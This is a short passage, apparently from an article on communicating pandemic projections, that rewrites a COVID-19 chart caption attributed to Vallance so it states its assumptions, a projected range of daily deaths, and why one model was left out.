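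Under these rules, Vallance's chart might have had this caption: "If infections keep growing as they did in early October, winter makes the virus spread more easily, and the new local restrictions have no effect, three models project a peak of 1,900 to 2,700 deaths a day. We have left out a fourth model because its figure for current deaths is already four times the actual number."
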